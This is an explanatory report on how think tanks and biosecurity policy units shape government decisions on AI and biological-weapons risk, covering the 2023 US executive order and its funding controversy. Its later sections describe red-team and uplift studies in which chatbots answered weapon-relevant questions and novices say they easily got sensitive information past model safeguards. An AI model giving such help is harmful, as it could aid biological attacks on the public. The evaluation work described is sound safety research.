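# How think tanks and biosecurity policy units inform government decisions on AI and biological risk

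## What biosecurity policy units do and how their influence can be checked

A biosecurity policy unit is a team, usually inside a think tank, that researches biological threats and advises government on them. Since 2023 much of this work has been about whether AI systems make biological attacks easier, at what point in preparing an attack they help, and what a government could do about it. The units collect public evidence, turn it into advice and try to reach the officials and legislators who make the decisions. Many other people give them advice at the same time, and it is often similar, so it can be hard to tell whether any one report affected a decision.

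The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London is a small, typical biosecurity policy unit. *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile by Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, counted nine staff in 2023. Sophie Rose, then CLTR's senior biosecurity policy adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2024 that it had separate teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management (transcript in House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Engineering biology*, 2024). CLTR says on its *About* page that it exists because urgent political business keeps pulling policymakers away from long-term dangers, and an outside group can lend them "extra hands". It also says there that it draws on private-sector risk management, the academic study of existential risk, and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good.

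In October 2023 CLTR published a report by Rose and Cassidy Nelson on AI and the development of biological weapons. It shows fairly well how such a unit works, but its argument depends on a few technical distinctions.

### Chatbots, biological tools and uplift

A chatbot is a general AI system, built on a large language model, that answers questions in text. A biological AI tool is a narrower model that developers train on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict the effect of a mutation. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the fear is that chatbots could teach novices what only specialists used to know, while some biological tools could advance the science and make new kinds of harm possible. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a benign example from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, where researchers used AI models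 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked.

The line between the categories has become less clear. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software, can perform the first interactions with biological tools. A person who could not run such a tool alone might therefore get an agent to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, discusses future agents that coordinate several tools across a whole course of research.

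Uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as internet search. An alarming answer from a chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine would have produced the same material. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, made this comparison in a 2023 explainer. It examined what biological threats exist without AI, then what AI tools change, and noted that malicious actors can already find the necessary information. Rose gave the Lords an example of where AI might make a difference. Laboratory experiments fail for obscure reasons, and a beginner usually needs a senior colleague to work out why. An internet forum helps a little, but a chatbot that answers at once and can look at a picture of the results might help much more. Several groups have since run experiments to test whether it does.

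In a podcast from RAND (2026), Steph Guerra set out two concerns beyond easier access to knowledge: AI could help someone get round controls on materials, and it could help design weapons that do not exist in nature. Guerra worked at the White House and the US standards agency NIST before joining RAND, a research institute.

DNA order screening is the control that comes up most often. Manufacturers make genetic material to order, and screening means that they check both the sequence and the customer. Piers Millett, who runs an international organisation for biosecurity in science, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that screening is attractive because a design on a computer hurts nobody until someone turns it back into biology, which is when a government can best intervene. Rose told the same session that screening was voluntary in the UK and that companies had no agreed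 definition of a "sequence of concern", a stretch of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. CLTR has argued for compulsory screening in separate work.

### From public evidence to advice

A policy unit's work begins with a decision that someone in government has to make. CLTR published its report on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the UK Government hosted the AI Safety Summit, when ministers were working out which AI dangers to take seriously. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warned that officials might overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. They set out to make "a more specific case for where and how" AI tools could contribute to misuse, because officials can't act on a general warning. If AI tools help at an identifiable step, a government can put an obstacle there.

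Policy units then gather evidence, mostly from published science and from what AI companies and researchers release about their tests. Interviews fill some of the gaps. For a report on AI and the life sciences, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023), a US non-profit, interviewed more than 30 people in AI, biosecurity, bioscience and governance. Interviews add practical knowledge that never appears in journals, but they also add the shared assumptions of a small field, so agreement among 30 experts who have all read the same papers is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent sources.

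The unit then breaks the threat into actors and stages. Rose objected when a peer used the phrase "non-state actors", since it covers both a well-funded terrorist group and an average individual. Rose said that enhancing a known pathogen was beyond what one would expect of an undergraduate trained in biology. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that works under contract to the US government, based its analysis on short fictional cases involving actors such as a dabbler, a disgruntled graduate student and a terrorist group. Nelson and Rose traced the stages from malicious intention to deliberate release. Other groups divide the process differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an AI laboratory's risk report, uses six stages, from ideation to the amplification of an attack's effects.

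If an attack needs seven steps, and the attacker's chance of getting through each is p₁, p₂ and so on, then the chance of completing all seven is roughly the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step has a chance of one half. The product is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance to 0.7 for four of the steps, the product becomes about 3%, almost four times as much, though no single step changed dramatically. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that ESM3, an AI model of proteins, could ease four of seven steps, and that a tool can add real risk without changing the chain on its own.

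Sceptics can use the same multiplication. If the chance of success at one step, such as the hands-on laboratory work, stays at one in a thousand, the total can never exceed one in a thousand, however easy the other steps become. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about whether such a step exists and whether AI makes it easier. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken the protection that comes from tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing. The multiplication is also crude, because it treats the steps as independent when a person who is good at one is probably good at the next. The chances themselves are guesses, and the ESM3 paper describes its own ratings of the steps as subjective.

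A unit must also judge how strong its evidence is. A model's score on a written test, a plan that volunteers write with the model's help, and a laboratory result are very different kinds of evidence, and a report that treats them as equivalent will mislead readers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the existing studies immature and often speculative. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts, said that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons, but it called the evidence "limited and contested" and said that laboratory evaluations may miss the complexity of real conditions. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued firmly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide a motivated user and that the standard safety assessments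 give false reassurance. Such judgements also go out of date quickly. CSET's explainer covers only the tools available in autumn 2023, so an official who relied on it in 2026 would be reading about a different generation of systems.

Before publishing, a unit checks for information hazards, meaning true information whose release could help someone cause harm. For example, a report that names the weakest point in a country's defences shows an attacker where to strike. The unit can leave the detail out, describe it in general terms, or give it to officials in private, but each option has drawbacks. The Global Risk Index, a ranking of biological AI tools in which CLTR took part, does not disclose the specific tools that reached its final assessment. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, lists this as a limitation. Outsiders cannot check a rating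 if they do not know what it rates. The field also has no settled rules for disclosure. Millett told the Lords that software security has established practices for reporting a flaw, but that these would not carry over easily to biotechnology and little work was under way on an equivalent. Rose was concerned that restrictions on information could easily catch legitimate research, because a dangerous line of questioning looks like a doctoral student's for much of its course.

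The recommendations come last, and good ones say who should do what. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, a CLTR paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues from March 2024, made three. The UK's AI Safety Institute and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), should regularly assess the risks of biological tools, using the scientific literature and expert opinion. The institute and the national research funder, UKRI, should fund research into technical safeguards. DSIT should also write guidelines for developers, voluntary at first. The paper did not ask for regulation, arguing that nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to define the scope of a law. That restraint makes the advice easier to accept, but it also makes its influence harder to detect later, because ministries commission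 reviews and draft voluntary guidelines anyway.

### Kinds of organisation and routes to officials

CLTR is an independent think tank that chooses its own subjects and gets its money from outside government, mostly from philanthropy. RAND and MITRE are research institutes with large government contracts. They work more closely with officials, and the government's interests as a client may shape the questions they study, although RAND also does work that no agency commissioned. University centres such as CSET and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have academic standing and produce policy papers as well as scholarship.

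Commissions can be government bodies or private ones. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a government body, created by Congress. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has an equally official-sounding name, but the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes it as a privately funded body of former high-level policymakers, founded in 2014, that presses the government to adopt its recommendations. Advocacy groups start from a position and campaign for it. The clearest case in this field is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

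These units all use much the same routes to reach government. The most direct is commissioned work, in which a department asks for a study and usually pays for it. Researchers also testify before legislators, which leaves a transcript. Anyone can respond to a consultation, and well-staffed units respond to many. The Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists nine responses to US agencies and commissions between March 2024 and October 2025. Private briefings range from informal conversations to theatrical visits. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts a 2023 visit in which the scientist Rocco Casagrande carried a sealed container of test tubes into a White House office building. Researchers who sit on advisory panels have regular access to government. Units also second staff to departments, where those staff draft policy.

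In spring 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had much more contact with policymakers than its published reports showed. Its *Our Work* page for March to May lists a policy brief for DSIT on how AI developers should govern risk, six commentaries to the Cabinet Office on draft risk assessments, written evidence to a Commons committee, Rose's appearance before the Lords, and a roundtable with the Secretary of State. It also lists a meeting with the Labour Party, which was then in opposition and took power about two months later.

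Timing also matters. NTI released its October 2023 report in London "on the margins" of the AI Safety Summit (NTI, *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards to Prevent Misuse*), when governments were already turning their attention to the dangers of AI.

### What a unit can and cannot know from open sources

Most of this work draws on public material. This is less limiting than it sounds, because the relevant biology is largely in journals, many AI models are open to anyone, and government departments are often too busy to bring the information together. Because the work is open, a unit can show the same paper to a minister, a parliamentary committee, an AI company and a foreign government, and any of them can check it for mistakes, which they cannot do with an intelligence assessment.

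But open sources do not show whether a particular group is trying to obtain a pathogen, how far it has got, or what the security services have already stopped. A unit can estimate what a certain type of actor could do, but it can only guess how many such actors there are. Partly for this reason, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that analysts combine numerical estimates with the judgement of national security experts.

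Outsiders are also losing access to some of the technology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) observes that restricting access to a biological model may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for anyone other than the developer to see what the model can do. Governments can negotiate access that think tanks cannot. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a reprint of the official announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely in computing credits and access to their models. The lab will first work on detection and vaccines rather than policy advice, but a government with its own technical staff will need outsiders less to explain what the models can do.

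### Four grades of proof

Policy units exist to influence government decisions, and their donors want to hear that they succeeded. Their claims of influence therefore need to be sorted by the kind of evidence behind them.

The strongest grade is documented use, meaning that the government itself commissioned, cited or answered the work. For example, NSCEB (2024), a white paper on the risks of AI in biology, marks some of its material as "Adopted from" CSET's explainer, so the evidence does not depend on CSET's own claims. The note proves only that the commission's staff read the explainer and found it useful, not that Congress did anything as a result.

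A record of contact is weaker evidence, because it shows that researchers briefed, testified to or advised officials but not that anyone followed the advice. The Lords transcript is one example. Another is *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026), which reports a June 2025 roundtable where the Federation of American Scientists brought government experts together with academics and industry. Advice has to reach officials to have an effect, but officials meet many people and sometimes hold a meeting so that they can say they consulted.

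A textual match is a later government text that resembles an earlier recommendation. It is stronger evidence of influence when the resemblance is unusual. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report that Ord wrote with CLTR, called for a "New Biosecurity Leadership Council", and the UK Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 set up a body with exactly that name. A match on better disease surveillance would be much weaker evidence, because every biosecurity group in the country wanted that. Matches can also be cherry-picked, so a fair count includes recommendations the government did not adopt. *Future Proof* also recommended that the Government screen all DNA synthesis and regulate the machines that make DNA, but after the 2023 strategy appeared CLTR was still urging ministers to commit formally to regulatory options for both.

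The weakest grade of evidence is an organisation's own claim of influence. Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, wrote that many commitments in the strategy "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations". Founders Pledge went further and told donors that the strategy relied on CLTR's expertise and network. Its statement belongs in this grade too, because it was recommending CLTR for donations at the time. So does the Future of Life Institute's (2024) statement that it played "a central role" in deliberations on how the EU's AI Act treats risk. Such claims may well be true, since the people who make them often took part in the discussions, but they are a reason to look for better evidence.

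A single case can reach several grades at once. Rose and colleagues say they answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence for the 2023 strategy and then joined roundtables with its biological security team, which counts as contact. The council's name is a textual match. When Baroness Willis later put it to Rose and Millett in the Lords that both sat on the new council, Millett described the advice it had been giving on DNA screening, so a unit that had proposed the council was now advising government through it. The case would count as documented use only if a Government text cited or answered CLTR's proposal.

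### Whether the decision would have come anyway

Documented use of a report does not prove that it influenced a decision, since a government may cite a report to support a choice it had already made. Showing influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice, and nobody can observe the latter.

The 2023 strategy shows how difficult this is. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the two years to June 2025, lists a lead minister for biosecurity, an expert unit at the centre of government and a system called the Biothreats Radar among the commitments fulfilled. CLTR had welcomed or asked for all of these. But the UK had just been through Covid-19 and already had a biological security strategy from 2018, so an update was likely regardless of who responded to the consultation. *Submission of Evidence to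 The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy*, another research group's response to the same consultation, describes the pandemic's effect on policy as profound and cites recommendations that a joint parliamentary committee made in December 2020, six months before *Future Proof* appeared. Rose and colleagues also trace the idea behind the council, a forum for outside expertise, to evidence they had given to a parliamentary inquiry opened in 2019.

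The UK would probably have written a new strategy and strengthened central leadership without CLTR, though the centre plausibly affected the design and name of the council. The case that a unit influenced a decision is stronger if its recommendation was unusual, if no other organisation was making it, if the government's position changed soon after the contact, or if an official with no stake in the matter later explains where the idea came from. Private advice rarely leaves such evidence. CLTR's briefing of Labour in spring 2024 may have shaped what ministers did after the July election or had no effect, and the only public record of the meeting is a single line on the centre's own website.

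## The 2023 US executive order on AI and the dispute over who shaped it

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers subjects from cloud computing to visas, but it mentions biological weapons repeatedly, and one section is mostly about them and synthetic DNA. Staff at RAND helped draft the order, a former researcher from Georgetown's CSET advised the president, and one philanthropic funder had given large sums to both institutions. Critics in the press and the Senate have argued that donors with a stake in AI companies shaped the policy from inside.

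### A box of test tubes

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector who led the biosecurity research firm Gryphon Scientific, went to the White House to brief officials on what chatbots could teach people about making dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, using a recipe supplied by a chatbot.

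Dance gives a slightly different account in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. In it, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned ChatGPT, filled the tubes and packed the box, which an unnamed colleague then took to the White House. The two accounts are consistent if Casagrande was the colleague, but it matters who did the preparation because Esvelt, unlike a novice, could tell a right answer from a wrong one. The box therefore proved that a chatbot could give an expert correct information, but it did not prove uplift.

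Semafor reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had hired Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, for more than 150 hours of red-team testing. Casagrande (2023) described the firm's methods to a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. Its scientists wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models made many mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times in a test that included versions simulating models from months or a year earlier. The simulated older models did significantly worse, and Casagrande expected the next generation to make even fewer errors.

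That statement dates from 6 December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order. In it, Casagrande acknowledged as a "major shortcoming" that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much chatbots help an attacker. RAND and Gryphon had run only a small, preliminary one. The White House therefore acted on a worrying trend and expert warnings, before anyone had properly measured this effect.

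The briefing is evidence of contact with officials. RAND later wrote that the prop "sent a powerful message to security officials", but RAND had worked with Gryphon, and its statement doesn't show that the briefing led to any clause in the order. Ben Buchanan, the former CSET researcher who advised Biden, said in a CBS News interview relayed by AlterNet that the administration had been "very alert" to the biological risk, and pointed to the order's "long section on bio". His account confirms that officials included biology deliberately, but not who persuaded them to do so.

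### What the order required

The order created a category called the dual-use foundation model, for large, general AI models that could seriously threaten security. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model belonged in the category even if its developer had added safeguards.

Companies building such models had to report to the government on their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, companies also had to share the results of any tests they had run to see whether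 a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors. This left a gap, because a company that had run no such tests had no results to share.

Section 4.4 of the order dealt with biology most directly. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to recommend ways of regulating the models. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to draw up a framework for DNA order screening, and agencies that fund life-science research then had to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report every year. Elsewhere, the order required agencies to review the security risks of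 their data before releasing it, including the risk that someone would use it to train a dangerous model.

CSET approved of all this in a guide it published soon afterwards, and was "particularly excited" about DNA screening. It also noted that a condition on federal grants would reach most biological research in the country but not a lone attacker without a grant, and that only Congress could close this gap. The order also left unclear whether the rules would cover benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Jaime Yassif of NTI was more hopeful about the order's reach, telling Science|Business in *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023) that the United States funds so much research worldwide that its standards would probably affect DNA suppliers abroad.

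### RAND and the drafting

The fullest public statement of the case against RAND is a September 2024 letter to its president, Jason Matheny, from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico investigation, which reported that RAND staff, including the senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on Section 4 of the order. Matheny had acknowledged before Biden signed the order that RAND was helping with it. After the signing, a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

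Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) lists the recommendations, and the table shows them beside Section 4 of the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and know who is running very large computations | Owners must report clusters; Commerce is to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers only |
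| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them against theft | Same threshold, but developers need only report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, and the government may hold back unsafe ones | Developers report test results; no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies and government share safety problems | No equivalent |
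| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of benchtop synthesizers must check their customers | Framework includes customer checks, enforced through federal research grants; no mention of benchtop machines |
| Suppliers must screen all synthetic genetic material above a set length | Framework includes sequence screening, enforced through the same grants; no set length |

Cruz overstated the match. Five of the six subjects reappear in the order, all in a weaker form, and the sixth is missing. Alstott had compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and the order contains nothing that strong. The best evidence in the table is the figure of 10²⁶. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so it was not an obvious number, and two documents six weeks apart are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. But the influence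 could have run in either direction. If RAND staff were already exchanging drafts with the White House that September, Alstott may have been telling senators about a threshold that officials had already picked.

The match on DNA screening proves much less, because many others wanted the same thing. CSET's guide notes that the government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended compulsory screening for decades, and that the health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. NTI also called for better screening in the report it launched in London on the day Biden signed the order.

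The evidence for RAND's part in the order is therefore a record of contact, supported by a partial textual match. This evidence is relatively strong, since RAND and its critics agree that it supplied recommendations and disagree only about how much of the order's text came from them. The drafts would settle that. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order.

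### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, think tanks and other non-profits for jobs that are hard to fill. The employee usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency may reimburse the institution.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such loan, based on documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university monthly.

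The reimbursement means that taxpayers, not a donor, paid the official's wages, which weakens the most damaging version of the story. The documents do show that a former head of CSET chose a colleague from the centre when nearly all of its money came from a single funder. But they are weak evidence of who wrote the order's biological provisions. The appointment was made at least sixteen months before the order, and the policy that the Examiner connects with Buchanan's time in the White House is the restriction on exporting advanced chips to China, which has nothing to do with biology.

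Other placements did depend on donors. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Congressional staff do not draft executive orders, so most of these examples bear on legislation. But fellows also worked at Homeland Security and the Defense Department, and the order assigned both departments work on biological risk.

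Open Philanthropy did not invent this practice. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, discusses an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid several people at OSTP while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI. Nor has the practice stopped. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in government with Open Philanthropy's support, recently started an "AI Rapid Response Fellowship", according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

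### Who pays, and what the critics object to

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. It gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy said $5.5 million of this was for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the other $10.5 million, given in October 2023, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. In every case Matheny could decide how to spend the money.

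The links to AI companies are also real. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic in autumn 2023, when the order was issued. Anthropic was a client of Casagrande's firm, and Buchanan now advises Anthropic.

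Critics draw two conclusions from these facts that are hard to reconcile. The people whom Politico quoted in October 2023 feared that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology firms. On that view, the funder's network was too lenient towards the industry. Cruz thought the order too harsh, and argued that it would discourage innovation and protect established companies from competition. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also mentions accusations from within RAND that its leadership was pushing the agenda of effective altruism.

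Cruz's letter needs careful handling because its main theme is that the administration wanted to censor speech, and he sent it less than two months before a presidential election. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". The foundation's main donor had shares in one of them, which is a relevant conflict of interest but does not give the company control of the foundation.

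### Purchased influence or scarce expertise

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had entered government in the way Congress intended. He added that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift to RAND because Matheny's record at CSET, in intelligence research and in the White House had impressed it. RAND points to its policies on conflicts of interest and on disclosing who pays for published research. A footnote in Alstott's Senate testimony repeats those policies but says that testimony is not a research publication, and the document does not name Open Philanthropy or any other donor.

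The timing mostly favours RAND, because an opinion bought by a donor should appear after the payment. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, warned senators in March 2023 that AI could help design advanced biological weapons, seven months before the larger of that year's two gifts. Alstott had earlier run a portfolio for the US intelligence community that included both AI and biosecurity. But Matheny had already led CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, so his warning doesn't show what he thought before Open Philanthropy funded his work.

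If the advice had been bought, it should also have benefited the buyer. DNA screening imposes costs on DNA suppliers and the laboratories that order from them, with no obvious benefit to Anthropic. The reporting requirements applied only above a threshold that no general model had reached at the time, so they would have affected the richest developers first and spared small competitors. Cruz's argument about protecting incumbents would have been stronger against the pre-release assessments that Alstott wanted, which the order left out.

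The claim that expertise was scarce also has a weakness, because the funder, Open Philanthropy, helped decide who the experts would be. It paid for CSET, RAND's training programme and fellowships. An official looking in 2023 for someone who understood both AI and biological weapons was quite likely to find a person who had worked or trained with Open Philanthropy money, even if all such people gave honest advice. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

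Selection of this kind explains the record better than the idea that the funder bought recommendations. No public evidence shows that the funder dictated a provision. But its money paid for many more people to work on one set of worries than on the others, which is a form of influence even if nobody changed their mind for pay. Evidence of bought recommendations would include a draft that changed after a donor objected, or a researcher who dropped a recommendation that threatened Anthropic.

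### What survived the revocation

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. The rescission ended the reporting duties for AI companies and the lower threshold for biological models. A new order in June 2026 gave agencies some similar tasks but relies on voluntary cooperation from the companies.

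OSTP had already issued its screening framework when the 2023 order was revoked, as CSET noted, and the National Academies study went ahead. According to the Center for Health Security, Executive Order 14292 renewed the rule tying federal research money to DNA screening in 2025 and called for a revised framework by 1 August, and the administration's AI Action Plan took up the same idea. The centre says this was one of its main recommendations for the plan, but because the rule already existed, the overlap shows little more than that the texts match.

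The renewal is also relevant to the argument about money. The new administration had no obligation to Biden's advisers and had just revoked their order, yet it kept the DNA provision, though not the duties on AI companies. That suggests the DNA provision could win support without the network that critics blame for it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had been slow to replace important Biden-era directives and had cast doubt on the screening policy. The White House's specialist biosecurity staff had also shrunk quickly after Trump's return. Three former officials said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity.

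## Experiments on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons

Since Biden's October 2023 order, researchers have run several experiments on whether chatbots help an attacker, with mixed results. Chatbots now outscore specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and beginners who use them do much better at computer-based biology tasks. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, in summer 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. Researchers still disagree about why and whether the result holds for the much newer models of late 2026.

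### Attack plans on paper

In January 2024, RAND published an early and widely discussed experiment, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It was a red-team study, in which people play the attacker to find out what a system would let them do. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people and asked each group to plan one of four attacks. Every group had the internet, and for each attack, one group also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. The groups had up to 80 hours, and judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

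The chatbots made no measurable difference, and DailyAI reported that no group produced a workable plan, whether or not it used a chatbot. But only four groups used each chatbot. With so few groups, one capable biologist in a group could matter more than the chatbot, and only a very large effect would have been detectable.

RAND wrote in the abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger claim, which RAND released with the final report, that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this was probably an overstatement, because the groups only wrote plans. A chatbot that adds nothing to a plan might still help someone whose experiment keeps failing. The stronger claim also does not follow from the result, because failing to detect a change does not prove that there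 was none. Mouton was more careful, and said that later models might close the gap that these could not.

### Test scores

In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge that people normally pick up in the lab. Its 322 questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, and they leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

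By then one OpenAI model, o3, had outscored 94% of the expert virologists. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said this had shocked his team at first. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, a model could learn much of it from text. But the test did not require test-takers to carry out the fixes they named.

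*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI with SecureBio and two universities, found that beginners with AI scored 28%. They beat the experts' average but got only about half the score that the best models reached alone. Much of the models' knowledge didn't make it into the beginners' answers, presumably because the beginners asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

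Across eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer, the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale AI also reported that the beginners with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. But the sample was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks over two months, and 47 people who could program did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some had evaluated language models before, so they probably knew more about prompting than the average beginner. The ratio can also be misleading, because on a very hard test a rise from 5% to 21% is a fourfold gain but still leaves most answers wrong.

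Scores on this test are not always comparable either. The developers of the AI model Beam excluded all 172 questions that need an image, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions, not 322. An official who compares Beam's score with another model's may be comparing results on different questions.

### Instructions that look right

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This matters more than a quiz score because someone who wanted to carry out the work would need complete instructions. But the finding doesn't establish whether a beginner could follow them.

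The other finding came from a paper by Brent and McKelvey, first posted in June 2025 and issued by RAND in its own version later that year. They worked through examples with current models and concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA. They called for new tests based on the elements that determine whether such a task succeeds, but warned that better tests might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

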